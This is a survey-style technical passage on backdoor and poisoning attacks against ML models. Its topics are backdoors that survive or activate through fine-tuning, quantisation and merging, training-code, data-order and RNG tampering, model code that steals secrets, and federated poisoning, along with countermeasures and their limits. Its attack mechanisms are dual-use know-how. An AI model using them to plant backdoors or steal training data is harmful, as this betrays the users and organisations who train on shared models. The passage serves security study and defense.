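Backdoor survival can vary widely between attacks and between tasks. In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted several backdoors in BERT and fine-tuned it on nine tasks. These attacks train the model to produce a fixed internal output whenever it reads a trigger, regardless of the rest of the text. The victim's fine-tuning, not the attacker, determines which label that output leads to. The table gives success rates after fine-tuning for two of the attacks, NeuBA and POR-2, on four of the tasks. The last column shows POR-2's success rate after a targeted repair.

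| Victim's task | No backdoor | NeuBA | POR-2 | POR-2 after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 8.0% | 75.9% | 99.6% | 10.2% |
| Long film reviews | 9.3% | 11.2% | 99.7% | 7.2% |
| Spam in company email | 0.4% | 31.5% | 35.4% | 1.0% |
| News topics | 5.6% | 34.8% | 91.4% | 1.4% |

Clean fine-tuning on long film reviews almost eliminated NeuBA but had hardly any effect on POR-2. Across all nine tasks, the average attack success rate was 45% for NeuBA and 91% for POR-2, compared with 11% for a model without a backdoor. The fact that fine-tuning removes one backdoor is therefore no reason to expect it to remove another.

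To repair the model, the defender first searches for words that produce the suspicious internal output. The defender then inserts these words into training texts, keeps the correct labels and adds these texts to the fine-tuning data. Because the triggers now appear with correct labels, the gradients act directly on the backdoor, which clean data alone cannot ensure. On all nine tasks, this brought the attack's success rate close to or below its rate on a model without a backdoor, and accuracy barely changed.

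The repair depends on finding the triggers. When these were whole words, the most thorough search found 77% to 86% of them, depending on the attack. Zhao and colleagues argue that a defender doesn't need to find them all, because different triggers lead to the same region of the model's feature space and correcting some also disables the rest. That argument wouldn't apply to a backdoor with a single trigger that the search missed, or to one with no trigger word, such as Wen and colleagues' length condition.

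### A backdoor that needs a learned prompt

The backdoors described so far have to survive adaptation, but an attacker can also design one that does nothing until the victim adapts the model, so that tests of the downloaded model find nothing. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) does this for visual prompt learning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less computation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user trains a border of coloured pixels, adds it to every image, and reassigns the model's existing labels, so that its label for one kind of fish, for example, might now stand for "automobile". With a suitable border, the model can then classify images for the new task.

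The attacker has to plant the backdoor before the victim's border exists, so BadBone alternates between two steps. The attacker first learns a border on data similar to the victim's, then holds it fixed and trains the model on images with the border and the trigger, images with only the border, and images from the model's original task. The images with the trigger teach the backdoor, and the others preserve normal behaviour. Two rounds were enough, and on the smallest model they took about 11.5 hours on one graphics processor.

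The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. Without a border, the backdoored model gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of images with the trigger, the same as a model with no backdoor and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 possible labels. After the victim had learned a border for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's label 98.66% of the time in a ResNet50 network, compared with 12.44% in a model without the backdoor.

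The backdoored model was also much more accurate on the victim's task (91.04% against 51.58%) because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. A customer would probably welcome this improvement. The drop in accuracy on the original task, from 76.15% to 72.03%, was a clearer warning, which a customer could notice by running the original test and comparing the result with the published figure.

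Yang and colleagues tested BadBone against three methods for detecting backdoors and three for removing them. Two detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all six backdoored models as clean. The third, MNTD, uses a panel of 50 classifiers. At least 49 of them flagged each of the two backdoored versions of one network, but at most 20 flagged any one of the other four models.

Among the removal methods, NAD left the attack with a 99.10% success rate in ResNet50, and D-BR reduced a smaller model's accuracy to 13.94% without removing the backdoor. CLP removed the backdoor from the smaller model, but accuracy on the victim's task fell from 77.52% to 52.10%, which Yang and colleagues count as a failure. However, the same network without a backdoor reached only 54.10% in their main tests, so CLP may mostly have removed the extra accuracy that came with the attacker's training.

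The attacker has to guess the victim's task. The attack still succeeded 97.64% of the time when the attacker used a different collection of similar photographs. When the attacker prepared for sorting faces by gender and the victim used CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but the model classified only 11.50% of clean images correctly. Random guessing among the ten classes would get 10%, so the victim would discard the model. The attack also requires the victim to reassign the labels as the supplier recommends. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems.

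### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Ordinary fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built FAB, an attack of this kind on language models. The harmful behaviour appears after the user fine-tunes the model and needs no trigger in the input.

Kurita and colleagues minimised the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. FAB does too, but also requires the released model to behave normally. The attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and adjusts the starting weights to increase that harm. A second part of the loss keeps the starting model's answers close to the original's, and a third adds random noise to prepare the attack for fine-tuning settings the simulation did not cover. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the attack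 was tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters and that it becomes much less successful when the user's task conflicts with the harmful behaviour.

Jin and colleagues designed a backdoor that needs both fine-tuning and a trigger to work. It targets image models whose owners retrain every layer. The attacker first fine-tunes several copies of the model and searches for a faint pattern that will work as the trigger across all of them. Next, the attacker trains the model on the expected task and the backdoor together. The attacker then hides the backdoor, without fully erasing it, by training the model not to respond to the pattern. This training stops once some other label scores higher than the attacker's by a set margin.

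In one test, the victim sorted aerial photographs into 45 kinds of scene, and the attacker wanted the model to answer "parking lot". The attack's success rate was 99.5% before the hiding stage, 0.01% after it and 87% after the victim's clean fine-tuning. The 0.01% rate is weak evidence of how well the backdoor was hidden, because at that stage the model classified only 2% of the photographs correctly, about as many as by guessing.

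Another test used images of lymph node tissue, and the attacker wanted the model to label them "no tumour". The victim fine-tuned a ResNet50 on images from three hospitals and used it at a fourth. The trigger changed the answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 71.8% of the tumour images. The best earlier attack reached 63.3%, but both averages were uncertain by more than ten percentage points, so this test alone doesn't establish that the new attack is better. The new attack had a much larger lead on the aerial photographs.

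As with BadBone, a wrong guess about the victim's data can defeat the attack. When the attacker and victim both used photographs of house numbers, the trigger changed 45.2% of the answers to the target digit. The figure dropped to 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits instead, though the task was still to recognise the digits 0 to 9.

Further fine-tuning can also partly undo a repair. Jin and colleagues pruned the fine-tuned aerial model by removing neurons that stayed inactive on clean images. The attack's success rate fell from 87% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. A defender would naturally fine-tune the model again to recover that accuracy, which restored it to 92% but raised the attack's success rate to 48%. A defender who tested for the backdoor only before this last step would have underestimated the attack's final success rate by more than half.

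### Quantisation and merging

Some adaptations change the weights without further training. Quantisation rounds them to a small set of values so that the model uses less memory, for example to run on a laptop. The fine-tuning survey describes an attack by Egashira and colleagues in which the released model behaves normally but turns malicious when the user quantises it.

Quantising a model rounds its weights, which can activate a backdoor that has no effect in the released version. Suppose a harmful response occurs when ten weights add up to more than 4. In the released model each weight is 0.3, so the total is 3 and the response does not occur. If the user rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5, each becomes 0.5 and the total rises to 5, which triggers the response. Any weight between 0.25 and 0.75 rounds to the same value, so the attacker can adjust the released model within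 these limits until it behaves well, without changing the quantised version. Tests on the original file would not reveal the problem, so a user who plans to quantise a model needs to test the quantised copy.

Merging combines models with the same structure, often by averaging their weights. This can weaken a backdoor. In the earlier example of a hand-set backdoor, a neuron outputs 5 and its connection has a weight of 4, which adds 20 to the score of the attacker's label. Averaging with a clean model that has zeros in both places halves the output to 2.5 and the weight to 2, so the backdoor adds only 5. That may be too little to change the answer, unless the attacker expected the merge and made both values larger.

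Merging can also create a backdoor that neither model has. If one model contains the neuron but not the connection, and the other contains the connection but not the neuron, the trigger adds nothing to the score in either model but adds 5 in their average. Testing the two models separately would not reveal this, just as testing a model before quantisation does not reveal the effect of rounding.

### Capturing the data used for fine-tuning

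In the privacy backdoors of Feng and Tramèr, fine-tuning copies the victim's data into the weights. The attack uses the fact that a gradient contains the input that produced it. Take a neuron with weights $w$ and an adjustable constant $b$, which outputs $w^\top x + b$ when this is positive and zero otherwise. If one record $x$ activates it, a gradient step changes both:

$$w' = w - \alpha g x, \qquad b' = b - \alpha g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{w'-w}{b'-b}$$

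Anyone who knows the values before and after the step can recover the record by division. If the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $g$ is 500, the constant falls by 5, and the weight for a pixel with brightness 0.8 falls by 4. Dividing 4 by 5 gives the pixel's brightness, 0.8.

Normally, later steps would overwrite this change. To prevent this, the attacker sets the surrounding weights so that $g$ is large and positive for the first record that activates the neuron. The step then lowers the neuron's total input so far that no later record activates it. Its gradient is then zero, so the record stays in the weights for the rest of fine-tuning. A neuron that responds to too many inputs is less useful, because two records in the same batch could both activate it and leave only a blend of the two. The attacker can prepare many neurons, each of which responds to a different small share of possible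 inputs.

This calculation assumes plain gradient steps and a neuron that receives the pixels directly. A neuron deeper in the network would capture features instead of the image. Feng and Tramèr extended the attack to transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

The hospital is at risk once someone outside it can read the fine-tuned weights. Hospitals may share an adapted model with partners because they cannot share patient records, or send it back to the supplier for technical support. If the supplier prepared the model in this way, it could compare the returned weights with the originals and reconstruct some of the X-rays used for fine-tuning. The hospital could prevent this by keeping the adapted weights to itself, or by leaving the layers that contain the altered neurons unchanged during fine-tuning. But it doesn't know which layers those are, and retraining only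 the last layer would not help if the attacker had put the altered neurons there.

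## How the training procedure itself can be corrupted

Feng and Tramèr's attack depends on weights that the supplier prepared in advance. An attacker who controls part of the training software can corrupt the model even if the dataset on disk and the starting weights are clean.

A single training step has the form

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\text{batch}, \text{loss}, \text{randomness})$$

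where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights before the step, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient. Separate pieces of software supply the parts. A data loader picks the batch, and an augmentation routine may crop or rotate the images. The model's own code computes its predictions, the loss code scores them, and a random-number generator feeds several of these parts. The optimiser then carries out the subtraction.

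A hospital that fine-tunes a model writes very little of the training software it uses. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, compare six ways to plant a backdoor and conclude that poisoning code requires the least from the attacker, who needs no access to the data or the model. They add that it could also affect the most victims.

### Loss code that plants a backdoor

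Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, altered only the code that computes the loss. Their attacker knows the task, the likely model designs and the general kind of data. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the settings or the finished model.

Normally, the loss code receives the model, a batch and its labels, and returns one number. The altered code also copies images from the batch in memory, adds the trigger, gives the copies the attacker's label and computes a second loss on them. It then returns a weighted sum:

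$$a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + (1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The rest of the training program lowers this number as it would any other loss. The triggered copies exist only in memory, so inspecting the stored dataset won't reveal them.

The weight $a$ serves the same purpose as $\lambda$ in the earlier attacks, but a blind attacker cannot test different values, so the code sets $a$ during training. It computes the gradient of each loss separately and uses the value between 0 and 1 that makes the combined gradient as short as possible.

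Suppose the clean gradient is (2, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (0, 1), with weights $a$ and $1-a$. The squared length of the combined gradient is $4a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a = 0.2$. The combined gradient is then (0.4, 0.8), and a small step against it lowers both losses by the same amount. With equal weights, the clean loss would fall four times as fast as the backdoor loss.

The table shows five of the experiments. The last two columns compare a model without the backdoor to one with it.

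| Task | Trigger | What the attacker wants | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | "Hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Naming objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | "Hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | The product of the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
| Counting faces in a photograph | One pixel | The identity of a person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
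| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | "Positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

In the face-counting test, the backdoor's trigger switched the model to a different task, so that the number it returned identified one of four people instead of giving a count. The film-review backdoor needs no attacker at the time of use, because anyone who mentions the director triggers it.

The automatic balancing may matter less than the paper suggests. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tried fixed, equal weights on the two-digit numbers. They say this reduced clean accuracy by at least 3%, but their own figures are 94.5% and 96.0%, a gap of less than 2 points. The backdoors still worked more than 93% of the time, so a blind attacker could have succeeded on this task by guessing the weights.

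Differential privacy, which weakened gradient matching, did not stop this attack. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used settings strong enough to block a backdoor from a dataset with 1% poisoned examples, but the loss-code backdoor still worked 99% of the time. The defence failed because the altered code adds the backdoor loss to every batch, not just to a few unusual examples.

The additional calculations take time and memory. An attacker can reduce this overhead by waiting until the model has nearly finished learning, or by altering only one batch in ten. Users would notice the remaining slowdown only if they knew how long training should take on their hardware. Automated tests did little to detect the attack when the paper appeared. In three of the most popular code collections for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework, the tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value.

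The paper proposes a more specific check of the computational graph, the framework's record of the operations that lead from the input to the loss in each training step. Computing a backdoor loss adds operations to this graph. An expert could approve and sign a clean graph, and the training program could compare the graph from every step with it. Comparing only some steps is not enough, because the malicious code can run only during the others. The check also assumes that the attacker has changed only the loss code.

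### Choosing the order of clean data

An attacker can also change only the order of the training examples and leave every calculation intact. Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and its loss on an example $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The gradient is $\theta - x$, so with a learning rate of 0.5 each step moves $\theta$ halfway to $x$.

If $\theta$ starts at 2, training on the example 0 and then 4 moves it to 1 and then to 2.5. In the opposite order, the same examples move it to 3 and then to 1.5. The later example has twice as much influence on the result as the earlier one.

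The gap between the two results is $\eta^2$ times the distance between the examples. At a learning rate of 0.01, it shrinks from 1 to 0.0004, so swapping two examples hardly matters, but sorting a long sequence still has a large effect. If the model trains on 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 fours at this lower rate, $\theta$ ends at almost exactly 4, while a random order would leave it close to 2.

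Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, applied this idea to neural networks. Their attacker controls a component that delivers the data, such as the data loader, the operating system or the disk. During the first epoch (one full pass through the data), the attacker records the examples and trains a small substitute model on them. After that, the attacker uses the substitute's losses to decide the order of the examples, for example from lowest to highest.

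The researchers tested two versions. One reorders whole batches without changing their contents. The other regroups the examples, so that a batch may contain only easy or only hard ones. The table gives the highest test accuracy that each model reached, as a range over four ways of ordering the data.

| Dataset | Normal training | Batches reordered | Batches reordered, new batches each epoch | Examples regrouped |
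|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 89.4–90.3% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 72.4–74.9% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews (news articles) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 90.1–91.0% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering whole batches did serious damage only when the batches kept the same contents throughout training. Drawing new batches in every epoch, as many training programs already do, removed most of the effect. It did not stop the regrouping attack, which still lowered the CIFAR-100 model's accuracy by 13 to 19 points.

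The figures in the last column understate the damage for the photographs. The models reached those figures in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data, and did little better than guessing afterwards. The news results are less certain, because each figure comes from one run and repeated runs varied by as much as 15%.

An attacker can even plant a backdoor by controlling the order of clean data. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of mislabelled images containing the trigger would produce, then draws 300 random batches of clean images and feeds the model the one whose gradient is closest. This uses the same principle as the gradient-matching attack on datasets, but the attacker selects images instead of altering them.

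The backdoor worked 91% of the time when the trigger spread over the whole image and the attacker could see the model, compared with 99.7% for ordinary poisoned data. The rate was between 49% and 68%, depending on the batch size, when the attacker had only a substitute model. A trigger made of white lines worked about 17% of the time with a substitute model, compared with roughly 10% by chance.

### Whether ordering attacks would work in long training runs

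In one test, Shumailov and colleagues rearranged the data only in epoch 10, and the model was still about 3% less accurate at epoch 100. But these were small models, and the CIFAR-10 tests in the table used a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for that optimiser. The researchers note that the attack needs a high enough learning rate, and many training runs lower the rate towards the end, which would weaken a late attack.

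The backdoor results are even weaker evidence about long runs, because the researchers tested the trigger right after delivering the chosen batches and did not check whether it still worked after many epochs of ordinary training.

Developers often train large language models on most of their text only about once, so an attacker may have no second epoch to rearrange. An attacker inside the storage system could read the data in advance, but would then have to rank billions of documents with a substitute model.

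### Malicious augmentation

The code that randomly crops, flips or rotates training images often comes from an outside library. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed that such code can plant a backdoor in a model without changing the stored images.

In their simplest attack, the transformation itself is the trigger. The routine rotates some images by 45 degrees and changes their labels to the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model assigned that class to every rotated test image, and its clean accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% for a normal model. A vertical flip was harder for the models to learn as a trigger. On CIFAR-100, it worked 92% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

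Someone who looked at the augmented images could notice the false labels, but two other versions don't change any labels. One uses an image generator, a neural network that produces new training images from existing ones. The attacker trains it to turn some images of the target class into images of another class with a trigger, and these keep the target's label. The backdoor is in the generator's weights, so reading its code would not reveal it. In the other version, the attacker picks the settings of ordinary random transformations so that the gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch. Rance and colleagues report that this works much better than choosing the order of the data, because the attacker can adjust the settings continuously instead of searching through random batches.

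### Predictable or biased random numbers

Training programs get most of their random numbers from a formula. The formula computes a long, random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed, so anyone who knows the formula and the seed can compute every number. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined how common frameworks choose their seeds. PyTorch normally gets its seeds from the operating system, which makes them hard to predict, but on 32-bit Windows it used the clock. Keras used a fixed piece of text by default.

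A predictable seed can undo differential privacy. In one federated learning library, the seed for the privacy noise came from the server's clock. At microsecond precision, a participant who can narrow the start time to a ten-second window has about ten million seeds to try, and a computer can search these quickly. The right seed reveals the noise, which the participant can then subtract.

An attacker can also bias the random choices made during training. Dropout, a common technique, switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step so that the model does not depend too heavily on any of them. *Dropout Attacks* (2023) describes ways to choose these neurons deliberately. The altered code switches off the usual number, so the output looks normal. The paper notes that the victim would struggle to prove the attack to an auditor, since random selection could have picked the same neurons.

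That argument is strongest for a single step. If dropout switches off each neuron at random half the time, the chance that it switches off a particular one in at least 90 of 100 steps is less than one in a quadrillion, so a record of the choices would expose a crude bias. But an attacker could switch off a neuron mainly when the batch contains tumours, while keeping its overall rate at one half. To notice this, the auditor would have to compare the choices with the contents of each batch.

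Attackers can target other random choices too. Prabhu and colleagues cite attacks on a model's random starting weights, where an attacker who knows nothing about the data can slow training or lower accuracy. A biased random number generator can also corrupt tests run after training. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) used one to falsify certificates of how well a model resists small changes to its inputs.

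### Tampering with the optimiser

The optimiser writes the new weights, so an attacker who alters it can change them in any way. The simplest sabotage is to scramble the updates so that the model never learns. A subtler attack would add a weak pull towards weights that contain a backdoor. If the loss alone would bring a weight to 2, and the optimiser also pulls it towards 5 with a tenth of the strength, the weight settles at about 2.27.

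This attack works only if the attacker already has backdoored weights for the same model, which is realistic when the victim fine-tunes a public model. The graph check that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed would not detect the change, because the graph ends at the loss and the optimiser runs afterwards.

An attacker could also change the optimiser's settings to strengthen poison that is already in the data. Fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues showed that a higher learning rate can greatly reduce the number of poisoned examples needed, so an attacker who can contribute only a few might gain a lot from raising the rate.

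### Model code that captures secrets

Some downloaded models come with their own code, which the user must run to load and train them. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required users to run such code.

In their scenario, an organisation fine-tunes such a model on private text, using computers with no outside connection. The organisation controls the data, the training scripts and the framework. The attacker wrote the model's code but never sees the data or the fine-tuned weights, and can only send questions to the model once it is in service. Keeping the weights private would have protected the hospital from Feng and Tramèr's attack, but does not help here.

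While the victim trains the model, the malicious code searches for strings such as passwords, access keys and identity numbers. It makes the model memorise them, but keeps this extra training out of the loss the victim sees. The attacker can later get the model to repeat the strings and check which answers are genuine.

Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where the secrets made up about 0.37% of the text. After fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters, they recovered between 98.4% and 100% of the secrets exactly. The model's scores on its intended tasks fell by 1% to 3%, and training took 13.8% longer. When the secrets' share of the text rose to 0.68%, the success rate fell to 67%, though they still recovered 85% from a model with 8 billion parameters.

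Four automated code scanners raised no alerts. The researchers had two commercial language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, review the code 30 times in total. Neither model identified the theft in any review, and they described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance. The researchers concede that a person who traced how data moves through the code might find the theft.

Differentially private training reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but it also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The protection may also be unreliable, because the malicious code runs inside the same program and, according to Li and colleagues, could switch it off.

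### The ByteDance intern

Insiders may be able to alter several parts of the training software at once. In October 2024, TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

Chinese state media reported in November that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in a Beijing court, alleging that he had altered code without permission to sabotage his team's training runs.

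Some online accounts claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost over $10 million, which ByteDance called seriously exaggerated. Anonymous posts also claimed that the intern had tampered with optimisers, random seeds and data loaders, but nobody has publicly verified these details. If the company's account is correct, the aim was general degradation, and nothing in that account suggests a backdoor.

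### What the countermeasures would miss

Code review works best against changes that are visible in the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say that inspection can reveal altered loss code, and Rance and colleagues suggest inspecting augmentation libraries. But someone who reads only the training code would miss an ordering attack that runs on the disk or a backdoor in an image generator's weights. Reviewers can also miss malicious code when they have all of it, as happened with the secret-stealing code.

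A developer can pin dependencies by fixing the exact version of each outside package and often checking its hash. This prevents a later, compromised version from entering unnoticed, but it also preserves any malicious model code that was there from the start. Prabhu and colleagues point out a similar limit in tools that sign software. A signature can show that nobody changed a library after its release, but the original may already have used an unsafe generator.

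If training is reproducible, a developer can train twice with the same data, code and seed and compare the weights. This could reveal interference in only one run, such as an insider's temporary change. It would miss altered loss code present in both runs, because the same code plants the same backdoor. It can also miss a biased random-number generator, whose output can be reproducible too. Prabhu and colleagues found that most frameworks test whether a seed gives the same numbers each time, but few test whether those numbers follow the right distribution.

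Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind each batch came from. A developer could commit to a seed by publishing its hash before training, then reveal the seed to an auditor, who recomputes the order of the data and compares it with a record of the batches. An attacker could still try many seeds before committing to one, but would gain little, because the ordering backdoor picks the best of 300 batches at each step. Finding a seed that produces ten such batches in a row would take about $300^{10}$, or $6\times10^{24}$, attempts.

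Committing to a random seed would not expose altered loss code, which can plant a backdoor whatever the order of the data. It also conflicts with differential privacy, because anyone who learns the seed can remove the privacy noise. The developer would need a separate, secret seed for that noise, and the auditor could not check that seed in the same way.

A verifiable training log covers more of the procedure. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the code, settings and batches used in between. An auditor can start from one set of saved weights, repeat the steps with a separately checked copy of the software, and see whether the result matches the next set. This would expose malicious loss code that runs throughout training, but an auditor who installs the same compromised library would reproduce the attack and approve the result.

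Repeating the whole run takes as much computation as the original training, so an auditor would probably check only a sample. If altered loss code was active in only one of the log's 1,000 segments, an auditor who repeats 50 segments chosen at random has a 95% chance of missing it. Different processors also round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, and an attacker can try to keep each change within that margin.

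## How participants in federated learning can poison the shared model

An auditor needs the data behind each step to check a training log. In federated learning, Comiter's main setting for algorithm poisoning, participants keep that data to themselves, so nobody else can repeat their part of the training to check for tampering.

### One round of federated averaging

Suppose ten hospitals want to train a pneumonia model together but may not share their X-rays. A server holds the shared model, with weights $\theta_t$, and sends a copy to every hospital. Each hospital runs some gradient steps on its own X-rays and ends up with slightly different weights. It sends back the difference, called its update, $\delta_i$. The server averages the $m$ updates and adds the result to the shared model:

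$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i$$

Then the next round begins. This procedure is called federated averaging. Google uses federated learning to train the next-word predictor in its phone keyboard, Gboard. Because there are so many phones, the server picks a small random sample of them for each round.

An update is only a list of numbers, so the server cannot tell whether a hospital got them by training on correctly labelled X-rays, by training on mislabelled ones, or by making them up. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that the federated learning software of the time did not verify that participants had trained correctly.

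Many systems also use secure aggregation, which hides the individual updates from the server because an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Suppose hospital A's update to one weight is 5 and hospital B's is 2. The two hospitals agree on a secret random number, such as 83. A adds it and sends 88, while B subtracts it and sends −81. The server adds these and gets the correct total, 7, without receiving either original update. This protects patients, but it also prevents the server from detecting a malicious update or tracing it to a hospital.

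### Replacing the shared model

An attacker can send a larger update to compensate for the small influence that averaging gives each participant over the shared model.

Suppose one weight in the shared model is 1, and an attacker who controls one of the ten hospitals wants it to be 3. Late in training, the honest updates average close to zero, because the model already fits most of the data and the remaining differences largely cancel out. An update of 2 from the attacker would therefore move the weight by only about 0.2, but an update of 20 would move it by about 2, to roughly 3.

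The same calculation works for every weight at once. The attacker trains a backdoored model with weights $X$ and sends

$$\delta_{\text{attacker}} = m\,(X - \theta_t)$$

After averaging, the shared model is almost exactly $X$. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. An attacker who doesn't know $m$ can raise the multiplier from round to round and check whether the backdoor works in the model the server sends out.

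In one test on CIFAR-10, 100 participants trained the model, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with a certain feature, such as green paint or racing stripes, as birds. One malicious update in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on other images. The success rate then declined gradually as honest training continued. However, the researchers measured the success rate on rotated and cropped versions of just three images per feature, so the test is weak evidence that the backdoor would work on other cars with the same feature.

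In another test, the participants were about 83,000 Reddit users whose posts trained a next-word predictor. The attacker picked the start of a sentence, such as "pasta from Astoria is", and the word the model should suggest next. Even a backdoor that tended to fade quickly still worked more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update. Backdoors lasted longest when the attacker inserted them late in training, because honest participants' early updates are large and overwrite them.

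In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) had one of ten participants try to make the shared model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. This participant trained on the false label, multiplied the resulting update by ten and sent it in every round. After three rounds, the model gave the wrong label with high confidence, but it still learned to classify other clothes well.

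Each team criticised the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues say that model replacement does not work until the shared model is close to its final state. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that the sandal attack needs the attacker to take part in every round, or its effect fades. This requirement is a serious obstacle when the participants are phones, because the server rarely selects the same phone, but not when they are ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

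Later attacks aim to make backdoors last. One of them, Neurotoxin, changes only weights that honest participants seldom update, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of federated poisoning. The backdoor survives because later updates rarely overwrite it, just as the embedding of a rare trigger word survives fine-tuning.

### Poisoning local data or crafting the update

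A radiology technician who can only mislabel X-rays has much less power over the shared model than someone who can change the training software. The hospital's software will train on the false labels and send an update of ordinary size, which the server averages with nine others.

Bhagoji and colleagues tried this by adding 1,000 copies of the sandal, all labelled "sneaker", to the malicious participant's data, but the shared model still classified the sandal correctly. In ordinary training, about 50 poisoned examples had been enough to plant the sunglasses backdoor described earlier.

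An attacker with less influence over the model can compensate by controlling more participants. In the word-prediction test, attacks using malicious updates from 0.01% of participants, or eight people, succeeded 50% of the time on average. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed 2.5% of participants for a similar result. On CIFAR-10, crafting malicious updates with 1% of participants worked as well as poisoning data with 20%.

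### Limiting the influence of each update

A server that can see individual updates can replace the plain average with a rule that limits extreme values. The simplest is clipping, also called norm-bounding. The server measures the overall length of each update and shrinks any that exceeds a limit $S$:

$$\delta' = \delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|\delta\|}\right)$$

In the one-weight example, a limit of 2 reduces the attacker's 20 to 2, so the shared weight moves by 0.2 instead of 2.

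A coordinate median takes the median of the participants' updates separately for each weight. If nine of ten participants send values near zero for a weight, the median stays near zero whether the tenth, an attacker, sends 20 or 20 million. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates. If up to $c$ of the $m$ participants may be malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $m-c-2$ nearest neighbours. The server then applies only the update with the lowest total, on the assumption that an update with many close neighbours probably came from an honest participant.

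These rules limit what an attacker can do in one round, but small changes can add up. With clipping, the attacker could still bring the weight to 3 after ten rounds of 0.2 each. The attacker can also shift the median. Suppose the nine honest updates run from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, so their median is 0. A large positive value from the attacker moves the median of all ten to 0.05, halfway between the two middle values. After 40 such rounds, the weight would have moved by 2. This assumes that honest training does not push the weight back, which is plausible for a weight that matters mainly when a trigger is present.

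Experiments confirm that moderate malicious updates can affect the shared model. When Bhagoji and colleagues sent malicious updates without enlarging them, a server using the median still produced a model that gave the sandal the wrong label with a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. Krum selected the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues show that Krum can even help an attacker. Honest updates scatter widely, so a backdoored model close to the current shared model may have the nearest neighbours. Krum then selects it, and the server applies it in full instead of averaging it with other updates.

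The server can also combine the participants' predictions instead of their weights. In *BRFID* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, participants contribute decision trees, and the majority vote of the trees is the prediction. When one third of the participants flipped up to 60% of their labels, the joint accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. The attacker controlled 100 of the 300 trees, so a wrong answer could win a majority only if at least 51 of the 200 honest trees also gave it. The same limit would apply to trees built for a backdoor, but this approach doesn't produce a single shared neural network.

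### Attacks designed for a particular rule

An attacker who knows the server's rule for combining updates can tailor malicious updates to it, which works better than sending moderate updates and hoping they pass. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes such attacks on Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. For each weight, the attacker estimates which way honest training would move it and pushes it the other way as far as the rule allows.

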